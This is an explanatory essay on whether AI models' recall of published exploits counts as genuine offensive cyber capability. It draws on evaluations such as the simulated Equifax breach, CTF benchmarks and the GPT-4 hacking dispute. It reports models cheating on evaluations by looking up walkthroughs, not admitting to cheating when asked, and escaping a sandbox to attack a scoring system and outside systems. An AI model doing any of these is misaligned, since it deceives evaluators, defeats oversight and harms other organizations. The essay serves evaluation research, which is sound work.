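# Whether memorized exploit knowledge should count as real offensive capability in AI models

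## Known flaws, unknown flaws and how AI attack skill is tested

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can break into other computers when connected to a command line. The model issues a command, reads the output and then issues further commands. AI companies, universities and government institutes measure this ability by giving a model a deliberately vulnerable system and checking whether it gets in. But many of the flaws in these systems are old and well documented. The model's training text may have contained the attack that works, so the model could be repeating it without working anything out. People disagree about whether such a break-in counts as real offensive capability.

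A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make the software do something its owner forbids. An exploit is working code or a series of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. A vulnerability can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it. What a model could have memorized depends on who wrote about the vulnerability or exploit, what they wrote and when.

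### The life of one vulnerability

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives an unusually detailed history of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. The US government set up the board to study major incidents. Log4j is a free component that Java programmers use to record what their software is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and thousands of other software packages contain it. In July 2013 an outside contributor requested a new feature and supplied the code, which the project reviewed and accepted. The feature let Log4j fetch material from another computer when certain text appeared in a log message. Servers log much of what strangers send them, and nothing prevented a stranger from sending that text, so an outsider could make a server fetch and run code of their choosing.

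Eight years later, on 24 November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw, a pointer to the faulty code, screenshots and a proof of concept, which is code showing that a vulnerability can be triggered. Apache's developers then prepared the fix in public, as volunteer projects usually do. They posted code for public review by 29 November, added the fix to the main source code on 5 December and tagged a trial version the next day, all without a security advisory.

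On 9 December a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted a redacted screenshot of a proof-of-concept exploit on WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone related to it, had found the flaw by studying Apache's trial version, but could not verify this. Reports of live attacks followed on Twitter. Apache brought its release forward and on 10 December published a repaired version and the flaw's official number, CVE-2021-44228.

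A CVE number is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability. The CVE program began in 1999, and the MITRE corporation runs it with US government sponsorship. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* likens it to a dictionary of the flaws in specific pieces of software. MITRE and authorized vendors and researchers, such as Apache, assign the numbers and can reserve one before publishing any details. The published record must give the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. It does not have to include a way to exploit the flaw, so many vulnerabilities have a CVE number but no public exploit.

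A repaired version protects people only once they install it. Installation was slow for Log4j, partly because the component sits deep inside other products and no list exists of who uses it. The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer, which looks right so far. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025 from Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, and about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw. Download counts don't measure how much running software is vulnerable, but ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites data on running software from the firm Contrast Security, in which 12% of Java applications still used vulnerable versions in late 2024.

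### Zero-days, n-days and the patch gap

A zero-day usually means a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, or an attack that uses one. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the word this way. By this definition, Log4Shell stopped being a zero-day when the email from Alibaba arrived. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat analysts, instead defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited in the wild before a patch was publicly available.

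These definitions can disagree about the same flaw, as happened in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) says that a core developer noticed the first signs of one critical flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and work on a fix stalled repeatedly. In August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The patch came out on 21 October, a day after the CVE numbers for this flaw and a related one began circulating online. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that exploitation attempts had started on 17 October. If those attempts were malicious, Google's analysts would count the flaw as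 a zero-day. The usual definition excludes it because the maintainers had known about the problem for two years.

The usual definition is more helpful for judging what a model might have memorized, because a flaw unknown even to the maintainers is unlikely to have left much trace in public text.

An n-day is a publicly disclosed vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. Older papers often call this a "one-day". Log4Shell became an n-day in December 2021 and still is one. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system, and it varies greatly. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, as an example of fairly fast patching. An update typically takes seven days to go out to 90% of a fleet's enrolled devices, and a forced restart comes only on day 11. The Firefox fixes they studied were in the browser's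 public source code for a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users.

During the gap, an attacker can study the fix. Comparing the old code with the new shows exactly what the maintainers changed, and so roughly where the flaw is. BoundaryX may have found the flaw this way.

A proof of concept may fall well short of the exploit an attacker needs. Often it only makes the program crash. A crash proves that someone has found the flaw and can reach it on demand, which is itself hard, but taking control usually means getting past further defences in the browser or operating system. Log4Shell required little further work because the flaw let an outsider run code more or less directly. For a memory error in the core of Windows, getting from a crash to control can be most of the work.

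### Three ways of testing a model

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security puzzle that the player solves by recovering a secret string, the flag, hidden behind one or more flaws. CTFs cover codebreaking, forensics, website attacks, taking programs apart and other skills, and people have long used them for competitions and teaching. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on AI attack tools and classed every benchmark they used as a "Jeopardy" CTF, a set of separate challenges with no opposing team. All the papers reported success as a yes or no for each task. This makes scoring easy, since the grader only has to check the flag, but a model that repeats a published solution gets the same score as one that solves the puzzle from scratch.

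Other tests ask a model to reproduce a known CVE. The tester installs a version of a real program from before the fix and tells the model to attack it. Two of the testbeds in Happe and Cito's review consist of 15 such CVEs each. The criteria for success vary. In the Firefox test by Xiao and colleagues, a proof of concept passed if it crashed the vulnerable build but not the patched one, which rules out a crash from an unrelated bug. A full exploit had to read a random secret from a file that Firefox's protections block access to, and it also had to work only on the vulnerable build. In their Windows test, the model's program started with an ordinary user's rights and had to gain SYSTEM rights, which amount to full control of the machine.

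The amount of help varies too. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues gave the models the patch without the maintainers' test for the bug, and no internet access. For Windows, they supplied both versions of the program, an automatic comparison of the two and Microsoft's short public advisory. A headline such as "reproduced eight CVEs" means little unless the reader knows what the model was given and what the grader counted as success.

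Cyber ranges are the most elaborate of the three. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, in which the model has to survey the network, break into one machine, gain higher privileges there and move on to the next. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) contrasts this with the separate puzzles of a CTF, and the British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, likewise says of its own tests that even expert-level CTFs examine skills in isolation. The institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. Scoring is less all-or-nothing than in a CTF, and Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gives both the average number of steps the model completed and the number of attempts in which it finished the whole chain.

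The institute used to adapt public CTF challenges. It moved to custom ranges because, according to Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), CTFs lack realism, are not complex enough for advanced systems, and represent defenders' monitoring poorly. A model also cannot have memorized the whole route through a custom range if nobody has published a walk-through, although individual machines along the way may still have well-known flaws. Some ranges, however, are public. One paper in Happe and Cito's review used GOAD, a practice network of five Windows servers whose many attack paths are partly documented online.

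### How exploits get into training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text and code, much of it from the public web, where security people publish a great deal. Researchers post exploits to demonstrate that a flaw is serious, or so that defenders can test their own systems. CTF players write up their solutions, teachers turn famous flaws into tutorials, and open-source projects keep every fix in a public history. The Board found that after the Log4Shell disclosure, people on Twitter shared variants of the exploit and ways of evading detection so that defenders could adjust. All of this is ordinary training material for later models, and nobody has to add it deliberately. A famous exploit will appear in many copies and wordings.

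Happe and Cito expect any public testbed to end up in training data eventually. They advise testers to randomize names, passwords and file paths so that no two copies of a test are identical. They also advise planting canaries, distinctive markers that help reveal whether a model has trained on the material.

A simpler precaution is to test a model on vulnerabilities that became public after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The training data should not include exploits for those vulnerabilities. Xiao and colleagues therefore chose Windows flaws from January and February 2026, later than the cutoffs of all the models they tested.

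Testing a model only on flaws whose CVEs were published after its training cutoff assumes, as Happe and Cito point out, that no research or exploit existed before the CVE was published. That assumption is false for flaws that attackers were already using. The fix for Log4Shell was public eleven days before its CVE number, so a model with a cutoff in early December 2021 could in principle have trained on the fix, although the CVE date would place the flaw after its cutoff. A test made up only of recent flaws also leaves out older techniques, even though real corporate networks are full of old software on which those techniques still work.

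Some people regard a break-in with a memorized exploit as contamination from the training data and conclude that the score overstates what the model could do against a new target. Others reply that attackers mostly use known exploits against unpatched systems, so fluent recall matters even if it reveals little about the model's ability to find unknown flaws. Evaluators have to take a position before they can decide which tests to build and which successes to count. A laboratory needs one to judge whether releasing a high-scoring model would endanger anyone, and defenders need one to know whether the score is a reason to install existing patches faster or to prepare for attacks that no patch yet prevents.

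## Recalling, looking up, adapting and working out an exploit

In January 2026 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke into a simulated company through a flaw that had been public since 2017. The simulation imitates the breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau. In the real breach, according to *Incalmo* (2025), attackers got into two web servers through CVE-2017-5638, a flaw in the web framework Apache Struts that had by then been public for two months. They found login details in plain text on one server, used them to break into database servers and copied sensitive data from 48 databases.

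In the Equifax test, Sonnet 4.5 had a command line on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard attack tools. It scanned a web server, recognized a demonstration program that ships with Struts, identified CVE-2017-5638 as a way in and wrote a working exploit. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic post saying that the model neither looked up the exploit nor had to revise it. Whether this was memory or skill depends on how the two are defined, and the test is a good case for defining them.

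### Four routes to a working exploit

Recall means producing an exploit from what the model stored in training. Look-up means obtaining one during the task, for instance by searching the web. Adaptation means changing a known exploit to work on the particular target. Derivation means working an exploit out from a patch, an advisory or the program's code, with no existing exploit to copy. A model can combine these in a single attack, for example by recalling an exploit and then adapting it when it fails.

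People who attack computers for a living learn most of these skills in courses. OffSec's *PEN-200 Syllabus* (2026), for a course that trains penetration testers (people companies hire to attack their own systems), has one module on finding public exploits and another on adapting them to the target. A more advanced course from the training company SANS covers patch diffing, which means comparing the code before and after a patch and is the first step in working out an exploit from that patch.

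Look-up is the easiest route to detect, because the model has to run a command to fetch the material. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched the logs of its own tests in 2025 and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded public walkthroughs of challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges from past competitions, and submitted flags it found there. Cutting off the internet stops most look-up but not all, because the test environment itself can contain answers. CAISI also found a flag that had accidentally been left in a configuration file the models could access.

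Unlike look-up, recall leaves no command in the log. The security blogger theartificialq (2026) encountered both while comparing models on practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized an old machine after the first scan and based its plan on the solution it remembered. The blogger then switched to machines newer than the models. GPT 5.3 Codex worked for an hour without finding anything, then began searching the web for other people's solutions. Using a target newer than the model therefore prevents recall of its solution, but not look-up.

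In the first case, the model's output more or less stated that it was working from memory. Testers usually have to infer this, for example by withholding the program the model is supposed to analyse. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the written description of a CTF challenge and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced some complete flags for picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. It is hard to see how it could have done so without having seen them before. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation, because every model CAISI checked tried to guess Cybench flags and none succeeded. On a harder set, NYU-CTF, no model produced a complete flag.

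A model that cannot recall a challenge's flag may still remember how to solve it. Benkraouda and colleagues therefore renamed the challenges, reworded their descriptions and ran each model again on the ones it had solved. The models solved most of them again, which is evidence that they weren't relying on memory of the titles or wording. But the programs were unchanged, so a model could still have recognized them and relied on memory. A failure on the reworded version also doesn't prove that the original solve came from memory. They ran each challenge only once per setting, and a model that solves a hard challenge once may fail the next time by chance.

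If a model's exploit matches a published one, that doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied memorization in Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), produced the next 32 exactly. Some of these passages occurred many times in the training data, as software licences do. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as a rising series of numbers, which a model can complete without having seen the passage. This was more common in code than in ordinary prose.

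Their patterns were very simple, and a model couldn't reproduce a long published exploit just by counting upwards. But parts of an exploit that the flaw dictates can match without recall, because anyone who understood the flaw would write them in much the same way. A match in arbitrary details, such as the original author's variable names, is much better evidence of recall. A large model may also remember an exploit that appeared in only a few places. Prashanth and colleagues found that passages that were neither common nor predictable made up about 4% of what the smallest Pythia model had memorized and 11% of what the largest had.

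Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, read the full logs of 1,435 CTF attempts. Two AI judges looked for the step where the model actually attacked the target and checked whether the flag appeared before or after it. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and human researchers classified those. The model had computed most of these flags and recalled only a few, so a flag with no visible source is weak evidence of memory. Milner and colleagues also tried checking only the command that first produced the flag. This check marked as suspicious 28% of the flags earned by a real attack and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and reading an exposed answer in another, depending on what came before.

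Asking a model how it arrived at an exploit won't settle whether it recalled the exploit, looked it up, adapted it or worked it out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their step-by-step reasoning. There is no obvious reason to expect models to be more reliable about where an exploit came from.

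Adaptation and derivation are easier to observe because they take visible work. In a clear case of adaptation, a known exploit fails, and the model inspects the target and changes the exploit to fit what it found. Derivation tends to leave partial results. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides the path from a known flaw to a full exploit into 16 steps that a grader can check separately, from reaching the faulty code, through triggering the bug, to taking control. A model is probably deriving the exploit if it works through these steps slowly and with mistakes, and probably not if it writes the finished exploit immediately. Neither inference is certain, since a model can retrace a remembered tutorial one step at a time.

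Testers can change the target so that recalling or looking up an exploit is not enough. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, and it lets testers configure the target's defences. An extra defence can stop a published exploit from working, and then the model has to adapt it or work out a new one.

Sonnet 4.5's exploit in the Equifax test looks like recall, because Anthropic reports no look-up, the flaw was years old and famous, and the exploit worked without revision. The only adaptation it clearly needed was filling in the server's address and the commands to run there.

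### Three things a model can remember

"Memorized" can refer to the answer to one test item, the exploit for one named vulnerability, or a general technique. An attacker could do very different things with each.

Milner and colleagues give a good example of a remembered answer. A challenge told DeepSeek V4 Pro to download a program and get the flag from it. Every download failed, and the model never ran the program, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. That flag is useless outside this challenge. Recalling it is the plainest form of contamination, which is prior or improper access to test material that lets a model score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

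A remembered exploit for a named vulnerability can work outside the test because the same flaw exists in real systems. The exploit for CVE-2017-5638, for example, can work on any server that still runs an affected version of Struts in a suitable configuration. How useful it is to an attacker depends on how many such servers remain, and the persistence of Log4Shell suggests that many systems stay vulnerable to some old flaws.

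When a model remembers the solution to a whole practice machine, as Sonnet 4.6 did, the exact sequence of steps is useless elsewhere because no real company has that machine. But some of the steps may be exploits for named vulnerabilities, which do work elsewhere. A tester who throws out the whole run is right that the score is contaminated, but may also be discarding evidence that the model knows some usable exploits.

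A general technique applies to flaws that nobody has yet described. Log4Shell and the Struts flaw are in different products, but in both, the software treats untrusted input as instructions. Someone who understands this pattern can look for it in other programs. Another general technique is to search a newly compromised machine for passwords and keys to other machines on its network.

When a human has this kind of knowledge, people call it expertise. *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, a doctoral dissertation, found that experts and non-experts follow the same process when they look for flaws, but differ in the variety of security experiences that guide their search. If that is right, remembered cases are a good part of what makes someone an expert. It would be odd to call the same knowledge a defect in a model, provided the model can use it on a case it has not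 seen.

There is good evidence that models can find vulnerabilities they have not memorized. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Because there were no public reports of these flaws to recall, the model must have relied on general knowledge of how software goes wrong and how to look for flaws. Finding a flaw differs from exploiting one, but the distinction between a remembered fact and a remembered technique applies to both.

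A test with new challenges rules out remembered answers, but not remembered techniques. Anthropic has entered Claude in live security competitions, partly because the challenges are new and the model cannot have seen the answers in training. Claude can still use any technique it remembers, as the human competitors can.

### What memory could supply in the Equifax simulation

Breaking the attack into steps shows how much of it a model could have brought along from training.

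| Step | What the model had to discover on the network | What memory could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | The web server's address, its open port and the software answering there | How to scan a network |
| Matching the flaw to the service | That this server ran the Struts demonstration program | That Struts has had critical flaws, and the number of a famous one |
| Breaking in | That nobody had patched the server | The exploit |
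| Moving on to the database | The keys on the web server and the name of the machine they opened | The habit of searching a captured machine for keys |

The second step requires both memory and observation. The model noted that Struts had had several critical vulnerabilities and chose one of them. It recalled the candidates from memory, but it needed the scan to learn that Struts was present and an attempt to learn whether its choice was right.

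Memory may also have helped the model with the overall plan. The Equifax breach is famous, so the training data very probably contains accounts of how the attackers got from the web server to the databases, and the simulation follows the same route. But the model could not have remembered where the keys were on this particular network unless the files that define the simulation were also in the training data.

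Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in two of five trials. The model had the same memory in every trial, so the failures suggest that having the exploit in memory was not enough, although chance also affects what a model recalls each time. Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on how much data the model took. The post that Schneier quotes says it copied all of the simulated personal data, while the step-by-step page lists "2+ database files".

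On five of the nine networks Anthropic tried, Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress without a toolkit called Incalmo. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had built it for earlier tests on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. It translates an intention, such as attacking a certain machine, into the commands that carry it out. The toolkit supplies both the knowledge of which flaw to use and the exploit itself.

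With this toolkit, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 took data from all 48 databases in the Equifax simulation. Without it, the model searched its own machine, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up. Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. That seems fair, but the comparison can't show how much the remembered exploit contributed, because without the toolkit Sonnet 3.5 never scanned the target network and so failed long before it needed an exploit.

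The simulated network also had no active defenders, who can make a remembered exploit nearly useless by fixing the vulnerability it targets. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) shows how much defenders can matter, using a smaller Equifax-style network of six machines. An AI attacker captured all six flags in under 30 minutes when nobody defended the network, but none in an hour when an AI defender on each machine secured it during the attack.

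These limits describe Sonnet 4.5, not later models. Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can consistently take over a whole simulated corporate network in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### "From scratch" or a "reproduction"

Anthropic's step-by-step page describes the Equifax exploit in two ways. In the account of the break-in, Sonnet 4.5 built a working exploit "from scratch". In the summary, its success involved "reproduction of a preexisting exploit". Both descriptions can be true. The model had no exploit file to copy and no toolkit to write one, so it wrote the exploit itself, but other people had published exploits of the same kind years before.

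The page also treats the exploit as evidence that the model understood how the flaw worked, not just that it existed. One success on a standard target does not show this. A model that had memorized a published exploit, and knew only where to insert its own commands, would have produced the same result and the same log as a model that understood exactly why each part was necessary. Outsiders also cannot search Claude's training data for the original exploit, as Prashanth and colleagues could with Pythia.

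If testers added a filter that blocked the usual form of the exploit but left the flaw open, a model that had only memorized the text would be stuck, while one that understood the flaw could look for another form. Results would probably fall between the two, because a model can understand some parts of an exploit and merely repeat others. This makes it hard to separate recall from skill using a single score. A model can also have both, since recall describes where the exploit came from and skill describes what the model could do with other targets.

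### Hard cases for the definitions

A model can remember a published exploit perfectly and still fail because the target runs a different version of the program. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) discusses a common form of this problem. Some exploits depend on exact positions in the target's memory, which vary between environments, so a model that relies on the positions it remembers will crash the program instead of taking control of it. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three of the best AI agents of the time on 80 real CVEs and found a similar problem. The agents often got exploit code to run but failed to trigger the flaw, and they consistently failed on targets that needed several components and a login.

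If a model recalls an exploit that doesn't match the target and the attack fails, a pass-or-fail score gives the run zero, the same as a run by a model that remembered nothing. If the model notices the mismatch and corrects the exploit, it has adapted the exploit. The repaired attack is better evidence of skill than an attack that works the first time, although both earn the same point.

A model can also recall an exploit for a flaw the target doesn't have. The web servers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* contain a Struts vulnerability from 2017, CVE-2017-9791, but it isn't the one used in the Equifax breach. A model that recognized the similarity to that breach and tried the Equifax exploit first could fail if the servers were patched against it. It would then have to check what the servers were actually running.

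Next, suppose the training data explained how a flaw works but contained no exploit for it, and the model writes one from the remembered explanation. By the definitions above, this is derivation even though the explanation came from memory, because there was no exploit to copy. A person who reads an advisory on Monday and writes the exploit on Friday without rereading it has also worked it out. For a famous flaw, however, the training data will usually contain both explanations and exploits, so nobody can tell which the model used. The Equifax exploit could have come from either. Flaws that had a public description but no public exploit before the model's knowledge cutoff give a much cleaner test.

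Applying a remembered technique to a new flaw is also derivation, however much the model remembers about similar flaws. Discounting it as memory would mean discounting most human expertise too. But some flaws are newer than others. Both Struts vulnerabilities let an attacker inject expressions written in OGNL, a small language, so much of an exploit for one would probably work for the other. Someone who had seen only the first exploit and then attacked the second flaw would be doing something between adaptation and derivation. In such cases, the label matters less than a record of how much of the working exploit already existed and how much the model had to supply.

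## The argument that recall is contamination

In April 2026 Anthropic largely stopped using known vulnerabilities to measure how well its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, could attack software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had nearly maxed out most of the company's existing tests. They also worried that when a test asks a model to replicate known vulnerabilities, it can be hard to tell new ability from cases where the model "simply remembered the solution". So they had it search real software for zero-days, which are previously unknown vulnerabilities, reasoning that any it found must be a genuine discovery because it could not have remembered them.

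Mythos Preview had already shown signs of drawing on memory. When asked to exploit a set of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it referred in a few cases to other people's published walkthroughs.

Carlini and colleagues claim only that memory makes such scores hard to interpret. The full argument for treating recall as contamination goes further:

1. A score on an attack test matters because it is evidence of an ability.
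2. The ability of interest is success against targets the model has not seen before.
3. A model can succeed by recalling an exploit without having that ability.
4. So evaluators should remove recalled successes from the score, or at least discount them.

Several of the difficulties with this argument had already come up two years earlier, in a dispute about GPT-4.

### The 2024 dispute over GPT-4

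In February 2024 a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could hack websites by itself. The group built test sites with 15 vulnerabilities and gave the model five tries at each. GPT-4 exploited 11 of them at least once.

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist who used to test web applications for a living, was not impressed. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) quotes a passage from the group that contains both sides of the later argument about recall. GPT-4 had a 100% success rate on two easy and very common kinds of attack, and the group suspected that the training data contained many examples of both. The group added that this hardly matters to a victim, because an attacker only needs to succeed once.

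Rohlf thought it unsurprising that a model could carry out textbook attacks using its training and the documents the group had supplied. He put more weight on a trial with about 50 real websites that the group had chosen because they looked old and badly maintained. GPT-4 found only one flaw in that trial, and the flaw exposed no personal information. Nobody knows how many of the 50 sites had a flaw to find, so comparing this result with the 11 in 15 success rate on the test sites can't show how much of that success came from familiarity.

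In April the same group published a second paper, on 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. They included flaws in website software, a Python library and a tool for managing containers (isolated environments for running programs). GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. Every other model the group tried scored zero, as did two vulnerability scanners. The group suggested that GPT-4 might have an emergent capability, one that weaker models lack, and that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

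Rohlf (2024) disagreed in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He found public exploits for 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities, most of them only a few lines long. The US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to each one, and its entry was often the first result on Google. The group's diagram showed that the agent (GPT-4 together with its tools) could search the web. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was joining up existing text and code, and that the paper had not shown it could produce an exploit of its own.

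He also tested GPT-4 on one of the flaws himself, giving it only the CVE description. It failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits contained. Someone with a copy of the vulnerable software might have found that detail by experiment, and this single attempt doesn't show what GPT-4 could have done with the same access.

Rohlf's objection is mostly about looking exploits up. By the group's count, 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, leaving four whose exploits it could easily have memorized. Since it exploited 13, at least nine of those were newer than its training data. The 11 vulnerabilities with public exploits may not be the same 11, but at least seven must be in both groups. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized exploits for those seven, so a web search is an obvious possible source.

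Rohlf could show that the agent had the opportunity to copy exploits, but not that it did, because the group had not released its prompts, code or the model's output. The fall from 87% to 7% without the description doesn't show whether the agent copied them either, because a description both identifies the flaw to attack and supplies search terms. An agent that writes its own exploits and one that only downloads them would both do much worse without it. Someone with access to the logs could probably have found out in an afternoon which the agent was doing.

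Rohlf called what GPT-4 had done "a legitimate use case" and said it demonstrated the model's value for automation. He and the Illinois group agreed that the attacks worked but disagreed about which ability the 87% measured.

The group later ran a test that answers part of his objection. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) collected 14 website vulnerabilities published after GPT-4's cutoff, withheld the descriptions from the agents, and checked by hand that the agents did not look them up. One copy of GPT-4 explored each site and sent in other copies that specialized in particular kinds of attack. Together, the agents exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five tries, though only 18% of all tries succeeded. A single agent given the descriptions did better, but by no more than a factor of 1.8.

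Zhu and colleagues call these 14 flaws zero-days because they were new to the agents, though all had CVE numbers and so were really n-days. But the agents had no earlier exploit in their training data and did no searching, so the 42% is hard to explain as copying. In one run, an agent even exploited a different flaw in the site from the one the researchers intended.

The agents still relied heavily on what other people had written. Zhu and colleagues gave each specialist agent five or six documents about its kind of attack, and without the documents, the success rate on individual tries fell by about half. GPT-4 could apply a published technique to a site it had not seen, which is more than Rohlf had found evidence for in April. But the flaws it exploited were mostly simple ones in websites, and the study gives no evidence that GPT-4 could have exploited a browser or an operating system.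 Later models can, and Anthropic has since reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recently patched Firefox flaws.

### One break-in, several abilities

A test score is evidence of a model's ability only if readers know how the model got that score. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares a test of an AI model to an exam on which two students both score 92%, although one reasoned through the questions and the other had seen the answer key.

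Angulo and colleagues believe prior access is contamination only when it lets the model reach the score by some route other than the capability the evaluator claims to be measuring. The analogy leaves out this condition, so it makes prior access look like cheating in every case. In an open-book exam with the same questions and marks, students who use their notes aren't cheating, because the examiner never claimed to be testing their memory.

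Whether recall contaminates a result therefore depends on what the evaluator claims the result shows. In its attack on the simulated Equifax network, Sonnet 4.5 used an exploit for a famous flaw from 2017. If the model already knew the exploit, the attack isn't good evidence that it can work out exploits from a description of a flaw. The attack still shows that the model can break into an unpatched server with that flaw, because using remembered knowledge is part of that ability, as it would be for a human attacker.

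The same applies to information a model looks up. Rohlf was right that web access undermined the claim that GPT-4 could exploit vulnerabilities without help, but it would not undermine the claim that GPT-4 can exploit them with a web browser, which real attackers also have.

In a more extreme case from July 2026, OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing tasks, with some of the usual safety settings deliberately relaxed. According to Angulo and colleagues, the models broke out of the isolated test environment and chained exploits to get into outside systems. OpenAI first said that the breach had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that the models had been attacking the scoring system. Either way, the affected scores are poor evidence that the models could solve the tasks. But breaking out of a test environment and into another organization's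 systems is itself a cyberattack, so an evaluator should exclude those runs from the benchmark results but still count them when assessing how dangerous the models are.

The claim that a score is evidence of an ability still holds, but it isn't enough to support the argument unless the ability is specified. In the contamination argument, that ability is succeeding against unseen targets.

### Unseen machines and unseen flaws

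A "target the model has not seen before" could be a machine or a flaw, and the argument changes a good deal depending on which.

If a target counts as unseen when the machine itself is new to the model, almost every company server qualifies, since nobody has published its address, configuration and file names. But if the server runs an old version of Struts, the model may have learned an exploit for it in training. The model can then succeed against an unseen target by recalling the exploit and filling in the details. On this reading, recall is one way of exercising the ability being measured.

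A model cannot recall an exploit for a flaw that nobody has written about, so a score made up of recalled exploits is weak evidence of how the model would do against new flaws. The contamination argument therefore works, but only for an evaluator who cares about new flaws in particular, and whether an evaluator should depends on how attackers operate. Carlini and colleagues, who gave the argument its clearest recent statement, don't think that new flaws are the only ones that matter. They write that n-days cause a large fraction of real-world harm and are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because an attacker can learn from the patch where to look.

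A model that fails against an unfamiliar flaw might still succeed against an unfamiliar company, because real companies run software with old flaws. It would therefore be a mistake to use the first reading to make the ability sound important and the second to show that recall doesn't count towards it.

Some targets fall between these two. A flaw can be new but closely resemble an old one, as with the two Struts vulnerabilities that involve the same small language. A familiar flaw can also be protected by an unfamiliar defence. An evaluator who wants to measure performance on "unseen targets" has to decide how different they should be from anything in the training data, which will depend on what the score is for.

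### What it takes to have a capability

A sceptic might object that if a model reliably produces working exploits, then it can produce them, whether from memory or some other way. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call a version of this the orthodox view and suspect that most people in machine learning hold it. On this view, a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds, whatever the source of its success.

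The philosophers Harding and Sharadin think the orthodox view is wrong. They imagine a man called Kevin who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without error. He has seen every vase before, with its label, and remembers them all. His perfect record shows that he is good at recognizing vases, but it is no evidence that he could spot a forgery he had not seen.

Their own proposal is that a model has a capability to do X if "it would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". They count a model as trying to do a task, without assuming that it has intentions, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. One way to check is to change the input. The output should change if, and only if, the change to the input matters to the task.

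They illustrate this with addition. A model asked for 23 + 34 should answer 57. Its answer should change if 23 is replaced with 24, but not if the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". A model following the instruction "whatever I ask, output 57" also gets the original sum right, but its answer stays the same when the numbers change, which shows that it wasn't adding.

A similar check would work for exploits. Renaming the simulated company should not change the attack, but installing a different vulnerable version of the software or adding a filter should. A model that is only reciting will produce the same exploit every time. Harding and Sharadin warn that it is often unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out memory. A model could also remember several versions of an exploit, including one that gets past the filter.

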